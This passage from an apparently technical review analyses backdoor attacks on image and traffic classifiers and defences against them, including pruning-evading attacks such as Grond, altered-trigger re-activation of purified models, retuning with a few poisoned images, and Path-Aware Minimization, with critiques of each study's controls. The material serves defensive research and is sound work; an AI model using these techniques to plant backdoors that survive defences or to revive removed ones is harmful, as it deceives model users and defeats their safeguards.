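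| I-BAU | 76.02% | 5.11% | 93.92% |
| FST | 13.10% | 13.11% | 99.92% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 13.12% | 4.37% | 99.00% |

Grond's attack success averaged 91.71% after the four pruning defences and 93.44% after the five fine-tuning defences. The next best attack averaged 84.53% and 64.19%. With a tenth as many poisoned images, Grond still averaged 86.61% and 84.82%. The defences lowered clean accuracy by between one and two points on average, so they did change the network.

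Grond trains against only the Lipschitz score, yet it also survived Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. This suggests that all three methods depend on an ordinary backdoor leaving a few neurons conspicuous.

Xu and Koffas also added the training step to existing attacks, and each then withstood Adversarial Neuron Pruning better than before. The gain was large for BadNets and blended noise, among others, but small for attacks such as WaNet, whose triggers barely alter the image. They suspect that such a slight trigger has no effect without prominent neurons. On InceptionNeXt, a more recent image network, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 2.37% when the attacker used Grond's trigger alone, but only to 92.02% when the attacker added the training step.

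Grond is less robust on some other networks. On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 17% or 24%, depending on which architecture the attacker used to compute the trigger. On a small InceptionNeXt, attack success fell to 2.17% when the attacker computed the trigger on a ResNet-18. The high averages therefore apply to one combination of network and dataset, although the attack also did well on larger images.

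Xu and Koffas ran the most useful experiment on the question of causes. They used the real trigger, which a defender would not have, to rank neurons by trigger-activated change (how much the trigger changes a neuron's activation), and pruned them in that order. For ten of the other attacks, they always found a cut-off at which attack success was low and clean accuracy was still high. For Grond, pruning the highest-scoring neurons lowered clean accuracy, and they conclude that Grond has spread the backdoor over many neurons.

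Another explanation is that the backdoor shares its neurons with the target class, which was birds on CIFAR-10. When Xu and Koffas replaced the trigger with random noise of the same strength, the attack succeeded only 1.28% of the time even without a defence, so it depends on a trigger that resembles the target class. If triggered images look like birds to the network, removing the backdoor neurons, even just a few, would make it worse at recognizing birds. Measuring accuracy on birds separately during pruning would help distinguish the two explanations. An even loss across all classes would favour a spread-out backdoor.

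It also matters how well the trigger works on a network without a backdoor. In one test, Xu and Koffas added random noise to the neurons of a Grond network. As they increased the noise, clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30% while attack success rose from 98.04% to 99.74%. They ran the same test on a clean network but reported only its clean accuracy, not attack success, which could also be high. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) computed a trigger that makes one vision network mistake cars for trucks. It succeeded on 95% of images in the backdoored network and on 91% in the clean version. Pruning defences should not be expected to remove the part of an attack that also works on clean networks, because that part does not depend on the backdoor.

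### Failures that no attacker designed

Pruning can also fail when nobody has tried to evade it. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to recognize hostile internet traffic. Their trigger was a slight variation in a value that normally stays constant within a connection. The networks classified hostile traffic with this variation as harmless at least 99.8% of the time.

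They pruned the least active neurons from all five layers, from only the last, and from only the first. None of this removed the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell when they pruned too much. They then checked whether something unusual about their set-up was the cause, but the backdoor survived every test. They ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly, and they reversed the backdoor so that harmless traffic looked hostile. They also tested whether the cause was dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them.

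To find out why, Bachl and colleagues computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. They expected the neurons pruned first to have high correlations and those pruned later to have low ones, but they found no such order, and many correlations lay between 0 and 1. They conclude that most neurons are responsible for both the backdoor and ordinary traffic.

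That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A neuron whose activation partly correlates with the trigger may have no more influence on the answer than neuron c. The pruning result is firmer because it comes from an intervention. The backdoor kept working without the quiet neurons, so those neurons were not necessary as a group.

Fine-tuning did not work either, although shared neurons should have received a gradient. Lowering the backdoor's success even slightly took longer than training the original network. One possible reason is that the gradient on an incoming weight is proportional to h, the input that the weight multiplies. The trigger value varied in 7 of more than 2 million connections in one dataset and in 965 of more than 2.3 million in the other. For a first-layer neuron, h is therefore nearly constant on clean traffic. If data preparation puts that constant close to zero,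 the weight hardly changes even though the neuron is active. A backdoor could therefore sit in dormant weights of active neurons, where a ranking of whole neurons would not find it.

The one partial exception fits this explanation. Pruning part of the first layer and then fine-tuning noticeably weakened the backdoor, mainly on one of the datasets. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their trigger and doubt the method would work in general.

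The same trigger was easier to remove from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a single end point, called a leaf. Bachl and colleagues pruned the leaves that clean traffic seldom reached. On one dataset the backdoor almost disappeared, and accuracy was still above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. On the other, about 30% of triggered traffic still got through, probably because some normal traffic in that dataset also contains the variation and reaches the same leaves. Liu and colleagues' idea of spare parts that only the trigger uses fits the trees rather well, but not the neural networks trained on the same data.

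*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes the second case, a clean-label attack on spiking neural networks. A neuron in these networks adds up its input over time and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The data came from cameras that record each change in brightness as a separate event. The trigger changed the timing of events but not the number of events at any pixel.

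Riaño and colleagues pruned the last layer of spiking neurons before the output, starting with those that fired least on clean recordings, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by four points. They did not fine-tune the networks afterwards. They tested two kinds of network on three datasets. Attack success did not change in three of the six settings and fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others. With three runs per setting, the standard errors of those falls were 11, 14 and 27 points, so even the largest could be due to chance.

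They explain the failure by saying that clean-label poisoning never touches the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean data already uses. But BadNets does not touch the weights directly either, and Gu and colleagues found neurons in a BadNets network that only the trigger activated. The explanation would be more plausible if it relied on the fact that every poisoned example also shows the target class, but even then it could not hold for clean-label attacks in general. In Xu and Koffas's tests, channel Lipschitz pruning reduced the older clean-label attack's success rate to 0.38%, while fine-pruning left it at 93.57%, so ranking neurons by clean activity missed some that another ranking found. The same may be true of the spiking networks, since Riaño and colleagues did not measure which neurons respond to the trigger or try another ranking.

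Ranking neurons with the real trigger can fail even on an ordinary backdoor. It failed on two of Tan and Shokri's four networks before they had tried to hide the backdoor. On one of these, pruning reduced clean accuracy to below 40% before it removed the backdoor. Tan and Shokri left both networks out when they evaluated their attack on pruning, so their before-and-after comparison makes the ranking look more reliable on ordinary backdoors than it was.

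### From a failed score to a claim about causes

Adaptive attacks do not show that the neurons pruned from ordinary backdoored networks were not the causes of their backdoors. When a researcher prunes some neurons and the trigger stops working, she learns something about that particular network. An adaptive attack produces a different network, with different weights, in which the same score selects different neurons.

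The attacks refute the general rule that neurons with a suspicious score carry the backdoor. A defender has to rely on a rule like this, but an experimenter who has the trigger can use the score only to choose which neurons to test, and base her claim on what happens when she removes them.

In Xu and Koffas's pruning experiment, the same score identified neurons that ten ordinary backdoors needed but failed to isolate Grond's. A meaningless score should have done badly on the ordinary backdoors too, and the failure on Grond is no reason to reinterpret the ten successes. However, those successes share the weaknesses of earlier pruning results, since Xu and Koffas found the cut-offs by looking at attack success and did not test the effect of pruning an equal number of other neurons.

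Adaptive attacks prove that the same architecture can carry a backdoor through neurons that a defence leaves in place, so the claim that the selected neurons account for the whole backdoor in an ordinary network needs separate evidence. But a network that could have learned another route in training may not contain one. Finding out whether a particular pruned network does requires experiments on that network, such as trying to restore the backdoor.

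The failures without an adaptive attacker are a bigger problem for generalizing from the successes. A researcher studying how backdoors normally form can set Grond aside as an artificial case, but not the intrusion-detection networks or Tan and Shokri's two ordinary failures, where training alone put the backdoor outside the neurons the ranking picked out. Cryptographically undetectable backdoors would limit every efficient score computed without the trigger, because any such score would flag neurons as often in clean networks as in backdoored ones. But Eggen and colleagues note that the proof covers only random networks with one hidden layer, and they only conjecture something similar for modern image networks.

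A backdoor's survival after pruning also doesn't show where the backdoor is. The pruning-aware attack moved it into shared neurons, and Grond apparently spread it out. Tan and Shokri's first attack may not have moved it at all, because they designed the retraining to preserve the paths that signals take through the network and change only their strength. Someone could check this by pruning from the retrained network the same neurons that the defence selected in the ordinary network. If the backdoor stopped working, the attack would have prevented the score from identifying the causes without moving them. If the backdoor survived, the retraining would have given it another route, but the pruned neurons would still have been necessary in the ordinary network.

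## Setting off a removed backdoor with an altered trigger

An attacker usually cannot edit a model once the user has repaired it, but he can still choose what inputs to give it. If his trigger has stopped working, he can alter it and try again. In the four-neuron example, removing a and b stops the known trigger, but an altered trigger that drives d to 3 still produces the target class. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) claim in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that altered triggers work on most purified models, meaning backdoored models that have been through a defence. They attribute this to the original backdoor remaining dormant in the network after the defence.

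Even before any defence, a backdoored network may respond to more than the exact trigger. *Belt* (2024) points out that approximate replacements for the trigger can also set off older attacks with strong triggers, and that some defences find these attacks this way. A defence might therefore teach a network to ignore the original trigger but leave it responsive to similar patterns.

To support their claim, Zhu and colleagues measure how closely a purified model's activations resemble the backdoored model's, and they search for altered triggers. Min, Qin and colleagues, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, also reactivate backdoors by querying purified models.

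### The backdoor existence coefficient

The coefficient compares three networks on the same triggered images: the backdoored model A, the purified model D that a defender made from it, and a clean model C. Zhu and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer of A by trigger-activated change, select those most related to the backdoor, and then take the neurons in the same positions in D and C.

To compare the activations of these neurons in two models, they use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, CKA records how similar every pair of images looks to the chosen neurons, then measures how well the two records agree. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In its common linear form,

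CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Finally, they rescale the similarities and average them over the network's N layers:

BEC = (1/N) Σ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S_DA is the similarity between D and A in a layer, and S_CA is the similarity between C and A. S_AA is the similarity between A and itself, so it is always 1. Replacing D with A gives the backdoored model's score, which is 1, and replacing D with C gives the clean model's score, which is 0.

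A layer's score depends on the clean model as well as on the defence. In an invented example, a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.85 for the purified model and 0.40 for the clean model, so the layer scores (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.75. If the clean model's similarity were 0.70, the same purified model would score only 0.15/0.30 = 0.50.

Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient often stayed high in purified models even when the original trigger almost never worked. It was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and high after FST. The researchers suggest that the first three methods resemble adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small harmful changes to its inputs, while FST mainly disrupts the backdoor by resetting the final layers. That would explain FST's high coefficient, because earlier neurons could still respond to the trigger after the final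 layers stopped turning that response into the target label.

A high coefficient is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than its name suggests. The purified model began as a copy of the backdoored one, so its neurons should resemble the original's even if they have nothing to do with the trigger. By contrast, neuron 17 of a separately trained clean model has no particular relation to neuron 17 of the backdoored model. The purified model could therefore score well above zero just because it started as a copy. Computing the coefficient for neurons that barely respond to the trigger would show how much of the score comes from this resemblance.

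CKA also discards part of what makes a backdoor work. Every image in the comparison contains the trigger, so subtracting the column means removes anything the trigger adds equally to all of them. A neuron that output exactly 5 on every triggered image would not affect the score. The score also doesn't depend on the overall strength of the outputs. Multiplying all the chosen neurons' outputs by 0.2 leaves the score unchanged, but in the four-neuron example this would lower the triggered margin from 1.7 to −0.06 and stop the backdoor.

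Using the coefficient to check a localization method has a further problem, because the coefficient relies on neurons chosen by trigger-activated change, which is itself a localization score. If that score selects neurons like c, which have no influence on the answer, the coefficient measures whether those neurons survived the defence and gives no independent evidence that they caused the backdoor.

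### Success before and after altering the trigger

For the main test, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with seven kinds of backdoor, including BadNets, WaNet and Blended, which mixes a trigger image into the picture. They poisoned 10% of the training images and gave each of six defences clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Before any defence, the attacks succeeded 98.26% of the time on average.

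They then searched for one small change that, when added to the triggered images, made the purified model give the attacker's label as often as possible. The change could alter each pixel value by at most 5% of its full range. In one version of the test, the attacker knew the purified model's weights. In the other, he could only send it images and read its scores. The table gives average attack success over the seven backdoors:

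| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

Across all six defences, altering the trigger raised attack success by 76.94 points when the attacker knew the weights and by 42.95 points when they could only send queries. Zhu and colleagues take this to confirm that the backdoors were recoverable.

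Some of these backdoors had not been removed, however. Neural Cleanse reduced the success rates of three of the seven to below 3% but left the other four unchanged, at between 97.07% and 99.76%. NAD left three more at between 48% and 75%. An altered trigger that works on one of these networks has not revived a removed backdoor, because the original trigger still works.

One column of results in the preprint is probably a copying mistake. The seven results behind I-BAU's 84.77% also appear, identical to two decimal places, as FT-SAM's results in a separate test with a different limit on the change. In that test, the attacker computed altered triggers on other purified models and used them on the target. Leaving I-BAU out would raise the average with known weights from 93.92% to 95.7%, so the mistake does not explain the high success rates.

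Average attack success in the transfer test ranged from 70% to more than 99%, depending on the defence. An attacker who can imitate the defence may therefore be able to prepare an altered trigger without access to the user's model. Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When the attacker knew the model's weights, altered triggers raised attack success from 56.84% to 92.08% after ordinary fine-tuning, and from 26.84% to 80.46% after CleanCLIP, a defence made for this kind of model. Here too, fine-tuning had left much of the original backdoor working.

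### The same search on clean models

Small changes to an image can also fool a network that nobody has poisoned. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and researchers can often find a single change that works on many images. A search for a better trigger may therefore succeed without using the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues checked this by running the search on clean models as well. The table compares average attack success in clean and purified models:

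| Network and images | Clean, weights known | Purified, weights known | Clean, queries only | Purified, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

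For the main CIFAR-10 networks, the search with known weights reached 85.00% success on models with no backdoor and only 8.92 points more on purified models. Much of the success in the main test may therefore come from ordinary adversarial vulnerability, and the rise of 76.94 points greatly overstates what a dormant backdoor contributed. Averaged over all four settings, success on purified models exceeded success on models with no backdoor by 17.59 points with known weights and 12.03 points with queries.

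*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) offers one explanation for such high success on clean models. It describes "natural backdoors", patterns that cause normally trained networks to predict a particular label because of biases in low-level image features. An attacker can exploit these patterns like planted backdoors. If a small pattern of this kind already leads to the target class, the search may find it in both clean and purified models.

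The backdoors that Neural Cleanse failed to remove also inflate the averages for purified models. Leaving out those four of the 42 CIFAR-10 networks lowers the average with known weights only slightly, to 93.3%, and the query-only average to 56.4%, just below the 56.98% for clean models. In the 27 networks where the defence had reduced attack success to 5% or less, the averages were 91.1% with known weights and 54.5% with queries only. These smaller groups contain a different mix of triggers from the clean comparison, so a gap of two or three points means little. The query-only results on these networks are not evidence that removed backdoors made the attack easier.

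The results with known weights are harder to interpret because the search also had a high success rate on clean CIFAR-10 models. When the clean rate is 85%, the rate for a purified model can be at most 15 points higher. Zhu and colleagues found that high success was difficult to reach under a small limit on the change to the trigger, but that with a large enough limit it came close to 100% for every defence they tested. Plotting success rates for clean and purified models at several limits would show whether the purified ones need a smaller change to reach the same rate, which is a better measure of a leftover backdoor than success at one limit.

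Tiny ImageNet provides the strongest evidence that purified models differ from clean ones. The excess over clean models was 31.28 points with known weights and 26.79 with queries, and the clean rates were low enough for a large difference to show. The share of this excess that comes from removed backdoors depends on how many backdoors the defences had left working.

### Reviving a backdoor or finding a new route

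The four-neuron example shows how an excess could arise without the old backdoor returning. Suppose a defence has removed a and b, so the triggered margin is −0.3. This includes +0.2 from neuron d, which still responds to the trigger. Add a neuron e with an outgoing weight of 1, which helps recognize real members of the target class and is inactive on these images. An altered trigger that raises e above 0.3 produces the target label. In a clean network with a margin of −0.5 and no response to the trigger, an altered trigger has to raise e above 0.5.

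The attack is easier in the purified network because the poisoning left something behind, but it succeeds mainly by activating an ordinary feature of the target class. Measuring attack success cannot distinguish this case from one in which the trigger works by driving d to 3. The excess attack success in purified models supports, at most, the claim that they are easier to push into the target class than clean ones. Showing that the original backdoor is intact and that a better trigger could set it off requires evidence about the neurons involved.

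Even the modest claim needs a better control. The defences might make any network easier to fool, for example by retraining it on too little data, in which case the excess would not come from the poisoning. SAU and I-BAU could have the opposite effect because they train a network to withstand altered inputs, so comparing their purified models with an ordinary clean model may hide part of a surviving backdoor. With queries only, the search succeeded less often on SAU's purified models than on clean ones, 43.23% against 56.98%. Applying the same six defences to never-poisoned networks and then running the search on them would separate the effect of the defence from that of the poisoning. Searching for changes that lead to each of the other nine classes would also help, because a leftover backdoor should make the attacker's class unusually easy to reach, whereas general fragility should make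 several classes easier to reach.

In response to this problem, Zhu and colleagues compared their altered triggers with general universal adversarial perturbations at NeurIPS 2024. They reported that the altered trigger activates the network much as the original trigger did, while the adversarial perturbation works quite differently. They also found that starting from the original trigger makes the search easier and faster, and that both triggers withstand random noise better than the adversarial perturbation.

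The similarity of the activations is the least convincing of these findings. An altered trigger is the original trigger plus a small change, so the two images should produce similar activations even if the change causes the target classification through a different mechanism. The advantage of starting from the original trigger is better evidence, because both starting points are tested in the same network. But a conspicuous trigger may obscure the features that identify an image's true class, which would help the search in a clean network too. Repeating both searches in a clean network would show whether the advantage is specific to purified models. The same control would help interpret the noise resistance finding, since noise may disrupt a strong visible pattern less easily than a faint one, regardless of what the network learned in training.

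Zhu and colleagues also report that, for most attacks, models with a higher backdoor existence coefficient were easier to attack with an altered trigger. This fits their account, but defences that resemble adversarial training could produce the same correlation even without a dormant backdoor. These defences change a network's activations more, which lowers the coefficient, and make the network more resistant to small changes of every kind, which lowers attack success. With only six defences per attack, the correlation is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

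Activation patching would test the claim more directly. The experimenter would first need to identify, by intervention, the neurons that carried the original backdoor. She could then run the purified model on an image with the altered trigger while setting those neurons to their values on the same image without the trigger. If the target label disappeared, that would show that the altered trigger depends on those neurons. She should also patch an equal number of other neurons, because disturbing any part of the layer might be enough to break a fragile adversarial example.

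### Altered triggers and pruned networks

Five of the six defences in the main test are modified forms of fine-tuning, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) describes Neural Cleanse as relying on fine-tuning too. The original *Neural Cleanse* paper offers neuron pruning as an alternative, but the main test included none of the dedicated pruning defences discussed earlier.

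Fine-tuning keeps all the neurons, so a stronger or slightly different trigger might reactivate the ones the backdoor used. No trigger can reactivate a pruned neuron, so an altered trigger that works on a pruned network must act through neurons that the defence left in place. The pruned neurons could still have been necessary for the original trigger, but a related trigger can reach the target class without them.

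*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) gives a limited test of this, applying a query-based version of the re-activation attack to networks trained on German traffic signs and defended with IMS (a pruning-based method), FT-SAM or SAU. IMS was slightly more vulnerable than SAU and about as vulnerable as FT-SAM. In half the settings, altered triggers succeeded against IMS less than 50% of the time.

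Those success rates are not clearly higher than a clean network would give. Zhu and colleagues' query-only search reached 50.87% on clean traffic-sign models, even though it had to find a single change for all images. The attack on IMS fitted a separate change to each image, which normally makes any network easier to fool.

The IMS study also measured how often the networks still gave the altered images their true labels, and found only minor differences between the three defences. SAU was better at preventing the attacker's label, but many of the images it kept from getting that label apparently got another wrong label instead. This looks more like general vulnerability to altered inputs than the return of a backdoor, which should send images to one particular class.

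## Relearning a removed backdoor from a few examples

Besides altering the trigger, which leaves the purified model unchanged, a researcher can train the model further on a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the backdoor returns. This tests completeness, the condition that nothing left in the network could help an attacker revive the backdoor. Min and colleagues ran this test on models purified by five defences, including Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and most regained the backdoor from a handful of poisoned images.

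### The retuning test

The test, called the retuning attack, adds a few poisoned images to a small clean set and trains the purified model on the mixture for five epochs, or passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, the mixture had 1,000 images, including five poisoned images for BadNets, one for Blended, two for a clean-label attack, and ten for SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. In the main setting, the original attacker had poisoned 2,500 images, so the retraining used at most 0.4% as many.

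CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, needed 10 to 35 poisoned images, and the Tiny ImageNet set grew to 2,000 images. Min and colleagues describe the number of poisoned images used as under 1% of the original poisoned examples. This is correct for most settings, but 35 out of 2,500 on CIFAR-100 is 1.4%. On CIFAR-10 they tested three network designs and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They averaged three runs throughout.

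Two comparison models received the same retraining. One was a never-poisoned control, and the other was a backdoored model corrected with the real trigger. The correction involved putting the trigger on 10% of the clean images, keeping the true labels, and fine-tuning for 20 epochs. The table shows attack success for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The first column of figures is the average before retraining, and the others are the results after it.

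| Model | Average before | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned control | 0.7% | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Corrected with the real trigger | 1.3% | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% |
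| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.57% | 99.97% |

The pruned models regained about 82% attack success on average over the four CIFAR-10 settings with at least 5% poisoning. The average for FST was about 85%, but that average also includes CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, for which Min and colleagues give no pruning results. In any setting, attack success never exceeded 8.12% for the never-poisoned controls or 6.28% for the models corrected with the real trigger.

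At 1% poisoning, the pruned models did better. Attack success returned to 87.11% for BadNets and 48.21% for SSBA, but only to 0.82% for Blended, below the never-poisoned control's 2.77%. So pruning can pass this test, at least with a single poisoned image. Min and colleagues chose the pruning threshold with the best combination of low attack success and high clean accuracy, as BackdoorBench does, so their pruned models were probably somewhat better than a defender's would be.

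### What the never-poisoned control rules out

Any network with enough capacity will learn a backdoor if an attacker trains it on enough poisoned images. So when a purified model relearns a backdoor, the result means little without a comparison to a network that never had the backdoor and was trained on the same images.

Attack success stayed low in the control models partly because Min and colleagues had looked for a number of poisoned images that would keep it low. They note that using ten BadNets images instead of five would have significantly raised attack success in a clean CIFAR-10 model. The comparison is still fair, since every model got the same images, but 100% against 0.20% may overstate the difference. For BadNets, the purified models needed five images or fewer, and a clean model starts to learn at around ten. Plotting attack success against the number of poisoned images for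 each model would show how many fewer images the purified models need.

*UNO* (2025), which studies removing training data from image generators, compares relearning in the treated models with relearning in a model retrained without the data. All the treated models relearned less than this control on handwritten digits and more on photographs of faces, though each figure comes from a single run. Without the control, these opposite results would have looked alike, because both sets of models would have seemed to recover something.

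Min and colleagues did not apply the defences to the control in the retuning test, a gap it shares with the control for altered triggers. The defences themselves might make a network learn a new trigger faster.

The model corrected with the real trigger cannot fill that gap, because it was first trained for 20 epochs to give triggered images their true labels and then retrained to do the opposite. It may resist the retraining because it learned to counteract the trigger, with the original backdoor mechanism still intact.

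### From retraining to a changed image

Since an attacker can rarely retrain a purified model, Min and colleagues also looked for small input changes that have the same effect as retraining. They trained a separate network to make a small change to each image so that the purified model's output on the changed image would match its retrained copy's output on the original. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, this raised attack success on triggered images by 66.13 points on average. Changes computed against one defence also worked on models purified by the other defences 32.1% of the time.

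The changes had little effect on pictures without the trigger, or on models that had never been poisoned. Min and colleagues conclude that the changes are not ordinary adversarial examples. The main doubt about the altered triggers of Zhu, Liang and Wu was that they might be. But the first version of the changes fooled clean models too. Min and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty whenever a change fooled the model corrected with the real trigger, which served as a stand-in for a clean model. The low success on clean models is therefore not an independent check, because they trained for it.

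The result shows that some small input changes fool purified models but not clean ones. It is less clear whether a leftover backdoor explains this, because it may be possible to find changes that fool one network but not the other for almost any pair. Training the same generator to fool one never-poisoned model but not another would test this.

### The path between two sets of weights

To explain why correction with the real trigger held up when the other defences did not, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the purified model, W₁:

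W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixed network is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the purified model at t = 1. For each t, they built this network without further training and measured how often the trigger worked.

As the weights were moved from the purified model back towards the backdoored one, models cleaned by ordinary defences typically had attack success above 20% again at values of t below 0.5. The model corrected with the real trigger was still at 2% or less there. Its backdoor did not return until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. Min and colleagues infer that ordinary defences stop too early, at a solution where the trigger fails but which is still close enough to the backdoored model for a little retraining to lead back to it.

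They also say that the backdoored and purified models lie in separate basins of the loss, with a barrier in between, but the evidence for this is thin. A barrier is a stretch of high error between two points where the error is low. On triggered images, the error is low for one model and high for the other by design, so it has to rise somewhere between them even without a barrier. On clean images, where both models have low error, they found almost no barrier.

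The four-neuron example shows what we can and cannot infer from where the rise occurs. Neurons a and b carry the backdoor, and neuron c outputs 5 when the trigger appears but has an outgoing weight of zero. If a defender prunes a and b, the triggered margin along the path is 1.7 − 2t, so the backdoor returns as soon as t drops below 0.85.

Suppose another defender leaves a and b unchanged and sets c's outgoing weight to −1.7. Neuron c then subtracts 8.5 whenever the trigger appears, and the margin along the path is 1.7 − 8.5t, so the backdoor returns only below t = 0.2. The second network is much safer than the first by the interpolation measure, but it still contains both neurons that caused the backdoor. The measure depends on how strongly the purified model rejects the triggered image, and a defender can produce a strong rejection either by removing the neurons that cause the backdoor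 or by counteracting them.

Distance between weights is also a poor guide because swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights a great deal without changing the network's behaviour. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) proposes a defence that uses this symmetry, together with low-loss paths between networks, to move a model away from the backdoored region. Its theoretical guarantee is that the method raises an upper bound on the loss for poisoned images, so the loss itself may not rise.

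### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues turned their explanation into a defence. It uses the defender's clean images together with images that carry a reconstructed trigger, from BTI-DBF, and their true labels. Each update has three parts:

W_d = W₀ − W

W̃ = W + ρ W_d / ‖W_d‖

W ← W − η ∇L(W̃)

W is the model under repair, W_d is the direction back to the backdoored model, ρ is the length of a step in that direction, η is the learning rate and L is the loss. The method steps a little way back towards the backdoored model, works out there which change to the weights would reduce the loss, and applies that change to W. The backdoor is stronger at the point it steps back to, so the gradient is larger, and training continues when ordinary fine-tuning would already have settled. (At the very first update W equals W₀ and the direction is undefined, so a working program has to begin in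 some other way.)

The table shows average attack success before and after retraining, and includes models corrected with the real trigger for comparison. The poisoning rate was 5% unless otherwise noted.

| Setting | Path-Aware Minimization, before | Path-Aware Minimization, after | Real trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning | 1.41% | 3.73% | 3.02% |
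| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

Min and colleagues write that the average stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets. This holds for CIFAR-100 and for the average of the four CIFAR-10 settings, but not for Tiny ImageNet, where SSBA recovered to 14.26%. Only two of the six individual settings are below 4.5%, but the figures are still far lower than those for the other defences.

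The defense lowers clean accuracy by about 1.9 points in the first setting and 4.9 points on Tiny ImageNet. A longer step back (a larger ρ) gives more protection but lowers accuracy further. Against Blended, for example, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut attack success after retraining from 33.29% to 0.30%, and clean accuracy before retraining from 94.03% to 91.99%. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender does not know which attack she faces, so they suggest that she pick a value that keeps clean accuracy above some limit.

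Another experiment tested whether the direction of the step matters by combining the reconstructed triggers with sharpness-aware minimization, which steps towards higher loss instead of towards the backdoored model. Retraining restored attack success to between 92% and 100% in those models. This is fairly good evidence that the direction matters, although on Blended the combination was already a weak defence, leaving attack success at 42.49% before retraining.

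### More attacks and weaker protection

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from Zhu, Liang and Wu, repeated both tests with up to ten attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They retrained on one to five poisoned images. The table gives the average attack success before and after retraining.

| Defence | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19, traffic signs |
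|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 17.07% → 51.35% | 34.73% → 82.03% | 10.64% → 63.54% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 27.22% → 52.98% | 21.25% → 37.94% | 15.89% → 73.29% |
| SAU | 10.83% → 77.73% | 20.91% → 85.51% | 9.28% → 45.64% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 12.86% → 45.18% | 14.82% → 64.61% | 0.00% → 31.89% |
| Correction with the real trigger | 0.44% → 10.04% | 0.00% → 4.24% | 0.00% → 0.40% |

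The general finding holds up, but Path-Aware Minimization looks much weaker than in the original tests, partly because several of the attacks use triggers that are hard to separate from ordinary features of the target class. But there is also a large gap on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, which both groups used. Retraining brought attack success to 58.10% in these tests, compared with 1.47% in Min and colleagues' equivalent setting.

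The averages for pruning include backdoors that pruning failed to remove as well as backdoors that the model relearned. One clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 97.52% of the time after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, before any retraining. In the six cases where pruning had reduced attack success to 5% or less, average attack success after retraining was 34.9%.

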